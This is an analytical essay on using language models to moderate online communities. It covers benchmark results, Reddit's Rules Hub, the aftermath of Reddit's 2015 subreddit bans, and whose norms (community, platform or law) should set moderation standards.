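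A model that imitates past decisions will also imitate inconsistent or biased ones. Alipour and colleagues found that moderators sometimes overrule each other, so the decision attached to a retrieved comment may be one that another moderator would have reversed. Moderators could choose and check a small set of precedents instead of using their whole log, though a new community would have to invent its first few.

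### Detailed policies and examples on Bluesky

Bluesky, a social network similar to X, has a more detailed policy than most subreddits. *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?* (Majumdar, Paul and colleagues, 2026) used this policy to compare instructions with examples. Its benchmark, *ModerationBench*, has four sets of 1,000 posts: random posts, posts that Bluesky had labelled as harmful, unlabelled posts that resemble the labelled ones, and posts from verified organisations. Two of the researchers judged each post against Bluesky's policy, and a third settled disagreements.

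The models received increasing amounts of the policy. The shortest version defined labels such as "rude" and "threat" in 242 words. The longest had about 3,000 words and included the policy's principles, what each label covers, and exceptions. The detailed rules roughly halved the share of random posts that models flagged and raised F1 by up to 25%. Without a list of exceptions, the models evidently flagged too many posts.

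This suggests that volunteer moderators might easily improve a rule such as "Be respectful" by adding that members may criticise public figures, and may swear as long as they don't insult anyone. The evidence is indirect, though. Bluesky does not publish its moderators' instructions, so Majumdar and colleagues used the rules of Hive, the company whose software applies some of Bluesky's labels.

Results for the random posts show what a moderator could expect when harmful posts are rare:

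| System | Precision, full policy | Recall, full policy | F1, full policy | F1, examples instead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 | 0.55 | 0.67 | 0.60 | 0.59 |
| Gemma 4 | 0.42 | 0.67 | 0.52 | 0.47 |
| GPT-5.6 | 0.31 | 0.58 | 0.41 | 0.42 |
| Bluesky's own system | 1.00 | 0.12 | 0.22 | |

Gemini's F1 was nearly three times that of Bluesky's own system. Bluesky's system missed most of the harmful posts but flagged nothing wrongly, while nearly half of Gemini's flags were wrong. That error rate would be acceptable in a review queue but not for automatic removal. The figures are imprecise because the researchers considered only 2.7% of the random posts harmful. With fewer than 30 such posts, a single one changes recall by about 4 percentage points.

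Gemini did almost as well with examples as with the full policy, but using examples was slower and 2.7 times as expensive. Each example-based prompt contained ten examples for every label, many with images. Gemma, which anyone can download, processed about 49 posts a minute with the full policy and 10 with examples.

Models did best when the example posts were typical of each label. Examples similar to the post under review worked badly and led models to flag too many posts, which seems to contradict Mazzoni and Failla's results.

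A likely explanation is that Bluesky had labelled all the similar posts as harmful. The only acceptable examples came from verified organisations and would seldom have resembled an ordinary user's post. A model given dozens of harmful posts that resemble a new one may well label the new one harmful too. Mazzoni and Failla retrieved both harmful and acceptable similar posts, which raised Jev's accuracy from 84.0% to 86.7% on an adapted version of the same benchmark. Moderators who give a model precedents should therefore include comments that they considered and allowed.

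Two models can also apply the same policy differently. Gemma labelled a vulgar message about Christ as intolerance, while Qwen 3.5 labelled it as rude. When two of the researchers judged which model's decision was better in such cases, they often disagreed with each other (kappa = 0.27). A longer policy may reduce such disagreements but is unlikely to end them.

### When the rules permit insults

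Communities like r/RoastMe need a model that can allow what it would normally flag. *GMP* (Dong, She and colleagues, 2026) tested this by applying four sets of rules to the same 2,000 texts. The rules were for comments on a live news broadcast, chat during an esports match, shopping reviews and discussions about coding. Each set allowed anything it did not forbid. The shopping rules banned all insults, for example, while the esports rules banned only a few kinds, such as insults based on gender.

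The models did worst on esports chat. GPT-4.1's precision was 0.72 under the shopping rules and 0.51 under the esports rules. Dong and colleagues suggest that the models react to offensive words and that their safety training overrides the rules.

That may be right, but the drop in precision is weak evidence for it. The esports rules permit far more, so fewer of the 2,000 texts break them, and precision would fall even if the model applied both sets of rules equally well. A model that catches 80% of violations and wrongly flags 20% of permitted texts would have a precision of 0.73 if 40% of the texts broke the rules, but 0.50 if only 20% did. These percentages are invented, but they produce almost exactly the reported drop.

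Three language models labelled the benchmark's texts for each set of rules, and people decided only the cases on which all three disagreed. If those models also tend to flag insults that the rules permit, other models will score higher for making the same mistake. Labels from people who take part in esports chat would make the benchmark a better test.

Adding two examples to the prompt raised average F1 on this task by 0.03 across six models, and by 0.07 for the coding rules. The gain is small, but two examples can hardly cover four different settings. A moderator of r/RoastMe could provide more, including harsh jokes that the community allows and cruel ones that it doesn't.

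### Open models that take a policy as input

Developers can also download guard models. Some, like Llama Guard 4, were trained to detect a fixed list of harms. Others, like Shieldstral and OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard, are meant to apply whatever policy the user supplies. Shieldstral is based on a model from the French company Mistral.

These models appeal to communities that do not want to send members' comments to an outside company. But a specialised model is not necessarily better. Majumdar and colleagues gave two of them Bluesky's full policy and compared them with the general-purpose models on which they were based:

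| Model | Random posts flagged | F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 4 | 7.5% | 0.24 |
| Llama 4, its general-purpose base | 6.7% | 0.44 |
| Shieldstral | 34.2% | 0.13 |
| Mistral, its general-purpose base | 9.7% | 0.35 |

Llama Guard's F1 was only 0.14 with its own list of harms. The policy raised that score, but not to Llama 4's level. Although its developers had trained Shieldstral to follow different policies, it flagged a third of all posts to find nearly all the harmful ones. Majumdar and colleagues did not test gpt-oss-safeguard, which might do better. A useful test would compare it with an ordinary model given the same policy.

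### Reddit's Rules Hub

Rules Hub, a language-model tool that Reddit announced in August 2026, lets volunteer moderators choose which rules the software enforces and what it does with suspected violations. They can also preview a rule before switching it on and read logs of what the software did, according to Reddit's description, which Hutchinson (2026) quotes in *Reddit expands test of moderation tools*.

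Reddit tested Rules Hub in more than 700 communities, then made it available to all new subreddits, and planned a wider release for later in 2026. It acknowledged that the tool was not ready to replace existing systems in larger or more complicated communities, Android Authority reports. Reddit also promised not to change communities' existing enforcement until moderators had helped test the replacements, according to The Next Web.

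Starting with new subreddits is cautious, since they have no AutoModerator settings to break. But they also have no past decisions, so the model must rely on the text of the rules alone. Their moderators will have few old posts to test a rule on, and may not yet know what they want "low effort" to mean.

Some moderators of established communities were unimpressed by Rules Hub. In *Reddit mods*, Scott quotes one who called AutoModerator "load bearing" and reported that Rules Hub could enforce only two of their subreddit's eight rules. Reddit's vice-president of community conceded that Rules Hub was "not even close" to replacing AutoModerator, but confirmed that replacing it was still the goal. The count comes from one subreddit, and Scott does not specify which rules the tool could handle. Still, software has to support a rule before anyone can measure how accurately it applies that rule.

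The reports of the launch give no accuracy figures for Rules Hub, and the benchmark scores are a poor substitute because Reddit may use a different model and different prompts. Moderators can get a better estimate by using the preview to run each rule on a few hundred old comments, including some they had discussed and approved, and counting how many of the flags they agree with. If a rule does badly, they could add its usual exceptions and run the preview again. A rule that still produces many false alarms can send comments to the queue for a moderator to decide.

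## When should a community's own norms not be the standard?

A community's norms should not be the standard when they require or reward the abuse of people who never agreed to them. Members of r/fatpeoplehate, which had over 150,000 subscribers before Reddit banned it in June 2015, posted pictures of overweight people for ridicule. *You Can't Stay Here* (Chandrasekharan, Pavalanathan and colleagues, 2017) reports that the subreddit's rules forbade "fat sympathy". A moderation model that was given those rules and applied them perfectly would have removed sympathetic comments and kept the ridicule. A classifier trained on the moderators' removals would probably have learned to do the same.

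Jurgens and colleagues ask researchers to respect community norms, but they cite r/fatpeoplehate as a community that celebrated behaviour others consider harmful. They suggest developing moderation tools together with platform administrators, policymakers, users and moderators. They do not explain whose view should prevail when these groups disagree.

### The case for a shared definition

Members of r/RoastMe and r/fatpeoplehate both mocked people in photographs, and a toxicity model might give their comments similar scores. But people pictured in r/RoastMe hold up a sign asking to be mocked, while the strangers pictured in r/fatpeoplehate presumably had no say. Even if r/fatpeoplehate's members agreed that the insults were funny, they could not consent for the people they insulted.

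Some norms harm a community's own members. Jurgens and colleagues point out that "keep up the weight loss!" may be encouraging in a dieting forum but dangerous in one that promotes anorexia. Members of the second forum might welcome the comment, and a toxicity model would not flag it. A shared standard that protected them would therefore have to cover more than rudeness.

A community's norms also don't reflect the views of people who stayed away because of them. Jurgens and colleagues cite the philosopher Nancy Fraser, who argued that norms of participation perpetuate inequality when a dominant group governs a public space. This can happen even in a well-run community. In a 2016 census of r/AskHistorians, 81% of the 3,893 respondents were men. One moderator told Gilbert that questions about women were rare and mostly concerned rape, sex and the age of marriage. An African reader chose not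 to answer questions about Africa because so many were negatively worded. A survey of active members would miss most people who made the same choice.

Researchers also need a shared definition to compare communities. The subreddit r/fatpeoplehate might have looked orderly if judged only by its own rules. To find out whether banning it reduced abuse, researchers had to apply the same measure to its former members wherever they went on Reddit.

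### What happened after Reddit's 2015 bans

Chandrasekharan and colleagues did this for r/fatpeoplehate and r/CoonTown, a racist subreddit that Reddit banned in August 2015. They measured hate speech by counting words:

1. Software found the 100 terms most characteristic of each subreddit, compared with a random sample of Reddit posts.
2. The researchers read ten uses of each term and kept those that people used mostly for hate speech. This left 18 words for r/fatpeoplehate and 23 for r/CoonTown.
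3. They matched each person who had posted at least five times in a banned subreddit with a similar user who had not posted there. The matched users had accounts of about the same age, with similar vote scores and numbers of posts, and came from other subreddits that the banned communities' members used.
4. They compared how often the two groups used the words before and after the ban.

| | r/fatpeoplehate | r/CoonTown |
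|---|---|---|
| Former members studied | 22,211 | 3,347 |
| Stopped posting (matched users) | 21% (10%) | 19% (16%) |
| Deleted their accounts (matched users) | 12% (11%) | 21% (13%) |
| Fall in hate words, hand-checked list | 91% | 81% |
| Fall in hate words, all 100 terms | 82% | 59% |

The last two rows show how much the gap in hate word use between former members and matched users shrank. Former r/CoonTown members used about 4 more hate words per 1,000 words than the matched users before the ban, and less than 1 more after it.

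Part of this fall was probably inevitable, because the words came from the banned subreddits and the earlier counts appear to include posts made there. It is more informative that former members did not simply use the words elsewhere on Reddit. The researchers examined 1,201 subreddits where former r/fatpeoplehate members had at least doubled their posting, and 275 for r/CoonTown. They found no statistically significant change in the use of hate words, either by the newcomers or by people who were already there.

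r/RoastMe was among the subreddits that both groups moved to. Its members already had norms for mocking people, which may have restrained the newcomers, though the study did not test this. Its word lists would also miss new slang and abuse in ordinary language.

The bans may not have reduced hate across the internet. Chandrasekharan and colleagues found 1,536 usernames from r/fatpeoplehate on Voat, a rival site where the banned communities regrouped. *Towards Intersectional Moderation* (Gilbert, 2023) cites research by Ribeiro and colleagues that found communities posted less after moving because of a ban, but could become more toxic. *When the Echo Chamber Shatters* (Trujillo, Rosenblatt and colleagues) describes the evidence on community bans as incomplete and mixed.

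The study therefore supports the modest claim that a site can overrule an abusive community without spreading the abuse to its other communities. It does not establish which communities a site should overrule, and Chandrasekharan and colleagues leave open who gets to define a group as deviant.

### The case for local norms

The history of r/AskHistorians is a good argument against letting the platform set the standard. The subreddit's founder was a libertarian who preferred minimal moderation. As it grew, members saw Holocaust denial and similar myths attract upvotes, at a time when Reddit's administrators and many of its users thought removing content violated free speech. The moderators responded with stricter rules than the site's. Gilbert worked with them on an ethnography of three controversies, including one in which they joined others to fight racism on Reddit. Under Reddit's policy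 alone, the subreddit would have had to tolerate some of the material its moderators were trying to remove.

A single mainstream standard can also hurt the people it is meant to protect. Gilbert cites work by Marshall on "civility" algorithms that remove posts calling out racism but leave the racist posts up. She also cites Gray and Stein, who describe Black women losing access to their Facebook accounts after speaking out against racism and sexism. A forum for Black women could allow angry posts about racism, and its moderators would be more likely to understand them than a rater outside the community.

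According to research on *procedural justice*, people are more likely to obey rules if they consider the authorities legitimate. Jurgens and colleagues conclude from this that detection systems should explain why a comment broke a rule. A moderator who belongs to the community can cite a rule that its members know, but a toxicity score comes with no explanation.

Volunteer moderators do not automatically have their members' consent. Binns, Veale and colleagues (2017), in *Like trainer, like bot?*, note that Reddit's moderators may be self-appointed, whereas Wikipedia chooses its administrators by a partly democratic process. Many Reddit users see the removals in r/AskHistorians as censorship, and some have sent its moderators death threats. The threats show that a subreddit's readers may not accept its moderators' authority, though threats are no argument against the rules. The case for local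 norms is strongest when members can question the rules and leave easily, and when the rules mainly affect the members themselves.

### Is there a neutral standard?

A shared definition also reflects somebody's norms. Binns and colleagues tested whether classifiers inherit the norms of the people who label their training data. They took 100,000 Wikipedia comments that crowd workers had rated for toxicity and trained ten classifiers on men's ratings, ten on women's, and ten on a balanced mix. They then tested each classifier against ratings from both sexes. The table shows average recall:

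| Training ratings | Tested on men's ratings | Tested on women's ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Men's | 0.46 | 0.42 |
| Women's | 0.47 | 0.43 |

This is weak evidence of inheritance, despite the paper's title. Changing who supplied the training ratings changed recall by only 0.01, compared with 0.04 for the test ratings. Women agreed with each other slightly less than men did, which may have made their ratings harder to predict.

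Lower recall means the classifiers missed more of the comments women found toxic. The paper interprets it as more false positives for women, meaning the classifiers more often flagged comments women found harmless. That seems to be a mistake, since the paper reports no such difference for harmless comments.

Binns and colleagues chose gender mainly because balanced samples were easier to get for it than for age or education, and they do not claim that it matters more than other differences. The choice of whose ratings to train on might have made a larger difference if the groups had disagreed more, as conservative and liberal raters did about anti-Black posts in Sap and colleagues' study.

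The paper's argument that no classifier is neutral does not depend on this experiment. Every classifier draws a line that some people would draw elsewhere. Even if everybody agreed on the training labels, the classifier would apply past standards to future comments. Binns and colleagues also accept that some communities may legitimately want a "safe space" with different rules from the rest of the internet.

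This is a good reason to state whose standard a model applies, but not to treat all standards as equally good. The members of r/fatpeoplehate and the people they mocked both had a point of view, but only the people being mocked were abused.

### Law, platform policy and community rules

A reasonable compromise is to apply the standards in layers. The law sets a minimum, the platform may add to it, and each community may add rules of its own. A community can be stricter than the platform but cannot permit what the platform forbids. The table shows how platform and community rules would apply to three comments. The verdicts are inferences from those rules.

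| Comment | Reddit's site-wide rules | Community's rules | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| A grandmother's story about rationing, in r/AskHistorians | Allow it | Forbid it | Removed |
| A joke about a volunteer's teeth, in r/RoastMe | Allow it | Allow it | Stays up |
| Mockery of a stranger's weight, in r/fatpeoplehate | Forbid it as harassment | Encourage it | Removed |

Moderation software could follow the same order. One model would check every comment against the site's rules, and another would check it against the community's. Either model could flag a comment, and the community model could not cancel the site model's flags.

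The site's model would need to be accurate, because communities could not correct its mistakes. If it flagged reclaimed slurs or jokes between friends, as many existing models do, it would impose the mainstream standard that local rules were meant to avoid. Sending the model's less certain flags to a moderator who knows the community would reduce this risk.

The EU's Digital Services Act is one of the laws that apply to moderation. Article 14, in the text published by the Council of the EU, requires online services to explain in their terms what they restrict and how they moderate, including any use of algorithms. Services must also enforce these restrictions diligently, objectively and proportionately, with due regard for users' fundamental rights, such as freedom of expression.

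Article 14 of the EU's Digital Services Act mainly limits how companies enforce their own rules. It does not define hate speech or toxicity, so nobody could train a model on it. Other laws determine what content is illegal. Article 16 requires hosting services to let anyone report material they believe is illegal, so someone whose photograph appeared in an abusive forum could file a report without being a member.

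Fundamental rights traditionally protect people from governments rather than companies. The legal analysis *Using Terms and Conditions to Apply Fundamental Rights to Content Moderation* concludes that Article 14 could in principle apply these rights to disputes between platforms and users. Its general wording would first have to become workable standards. The article also refers only to service providers, not volunteer moderators, so it is unclear what it would mean for a subreddit's ban on jokes.

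Reddit's site-wide rules ban communities and users that incite violence or "promote hate based on identity or vulnerability", and also require users to follow each community's own rules. Moderators must uphold the site's policy and remove and report violations, according to Reddit's *AB 587 Terms of Service Report*. Reddit can warn, ban or quarantine a community that repeatedly breaks the policy. A quarantine hides the community from searches and recommendations. Research that Gilbert cites found that quarantines kept newcomers away but may not have made the communities less toxic.

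Reddit seldom gives hate as the reason for banning a whole community. It reports that 76.7% of community bans in the second half of 2025 were for spam, and 98.4% of the rest were for lack of moderation. That leaves about 0.4% of all bans for every other reason. Some communities banned as unmoderated may also have been full of abuse, so the figure does not show how many hateful communities Reddit closed. But it suggests that administrators enforce the site's minimum standards mostly on individual posts and users.

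### When the platform changes its policy

Platform policies can change quickly. Gilbert reports that Reddit had no official limits on content until May 2011. Its chief executive later promised not to ban legal content even if he found it odious. The anti-harassment policy followed in 2015. Fortune (2020) reported that Reddit banned r/The_Donald, a subreddit for supporters of Donald Trump, in June 2020 after introducing a rule against promoting hate. r/The_Donald was one of the subreddits where former members of r/CoonTown had become more active five years earlier.

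On 7 January 2025, Meta loosened its hate speech policy for Facebook, Instagram and Threads and renamed it "hateful conduct". The new version allows people to call others mentally ill because of their gender or sexual orientation. It no longer mentions that hate speech can lead to offline violence, as Schneider (2025) explains in *Meta removes many hate speech protections*. Meta still banned slurs and Holocaust denial, Fortune (2025) reported.

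Meta's *Hateful Conduct* policy still covers direct attacks on people for characteristics such as race, religion and sexual orientation. Two versions of the policy can therefore protect the same groups but define an attack differently, and a researcher who compared only the lists of protected groups would miss the change.

A change like this can make a model less accurate even though the model and the test comments stay the same. Suppose a test set contains 100 comments that break the old policy, ten of which call gay people mentally ill. A model flags 100 comments and catches 80 of the violations, including all ten of those. Its precision and recall are both 0.80. The new policy allows those ten comments, so only 90 comments break the rules and the model has caught 70 of them. Precision falls to 0.70 and recall to 0.78.

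Researchers who base a benchmark on a platform's policy therefore need to state which version they used. Mazzoni and Failla's test of Facebook's hate speech policy, for instance, is hard to interpret without a date. Detailed labels would also help. If a dataset separates claims of mental illness from slurs and threats, researchers can relabel that one category, whereas with a single "hateful" label somebody has to read the comments again.

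A rule-conditioned model would need only new instructions to follow Meta's current policy, but labels made under the old policy may still suit some communities. When a platform relaxes its minimum standards, communities have to rely more on their own rules. A Facebook group for gay people could forbid the newly permitted insults, and a model trained on the old policy might serve it better than one that follows the current policy.

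Enforcement can change along with the written policy. Meta moved from looking for hateful content itself towards relying on users' reports, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Meta rejects claims 2025 policy changes fueled rise in antisemitic content*. If a dataset labelled recent posts by whether Meta had removed them, more of the posts labelled acceptable would probably be ones that nobody had reported. Meta denies that its changes increased antisemitic content.

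### Who sets the minimum?

The layers determine which rule takes precedence, but not who should write the rules. Companies mostly set platform rules themselves, and they may respond more to pressure than to principle. Gilbert cites research by Habib and Nithyanand, which found that Reddit typically acted against whole communities after negative media coverage. An abusive community that journalists overlooked could presumably last longer.

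Companies can also be unsure of their own definitions. Reddit's 2020 rule on hate, which applied to all its communities, at first excluded groups "in the majority" from protection. By 1 July, within days of the announcement, Reddit had deleted the references to the majority, according to The Future of Free Speech's *Scope Creep* (2023). Whether to protect dominant groups is one of the five decisions that Khurana and colleagues ask anyone defining hate speech to make.

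The law can override a company's choice, but people disagree about what the law requires. Sharma (2025) argues in *Meta's recent changes to its Hateful Conduct Community Standards place marginalised groups at serious risk* that Meta's new policy probably breaches the company's duties under the UK's Online Safety Act. This is a legal argument, not a court ruling. Laws also vary between countries, so a subreddit with members in Britain, Germany and the United States has no single legal minimum.

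Individual cases can be just as hard. Meta's policy protects refugees and migrants from "the most severe attacks", so someone has to decide how severe an attack is. In September 2026 the Oversight Board, which Meta created to review its moderation decisions, considered an AI-generated video that faked a British local politician's views on immigration. Meta had left the video up, but the Board found in *AI Video Faking UK Politician's Immigration Views* that it contained hate speech against refugees and should come down.

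Constantin (2026) reports in *Oversight Board says Meta's deepfake rules are fundamentally inadequate* that the Board also ordered the removal of a fake video of a Muslim campaigner and made nine recommendations. The same month, the Board took up a Facebook post about African immigrants filling Ukraine's labour shortage (Oversight Board, *Board to Probe Policies on Migration Commentary in Ukraine Case*, 2026). Cases like these can clarify a policy, but a board that publishes reasoned decisions on single posts can review only a tiny share of posts.

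The Digital Services Act gives users a way to challenge moderation decisions. Larger platforms must accept complaints for at least six months after a decision, and they may not rely entirely on software to resolve them. Both the person who posted the content and the person who reported it can complain. Either can then take the dispute to an independent out-of-court body. That body cannot impose a binding settlement, so a platform that loses can keep its original decision unless a court intervenes.

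Appeals could also improve training data. A dataset would label the video of the politician acceptable if it were built from Meta's first decision, but hate speech if it were built from the Board's. Researchers should keep both decisions, with their dates and the policy in force at the time, so that model developers can see the case was disputed and choose whose judgment to follow.
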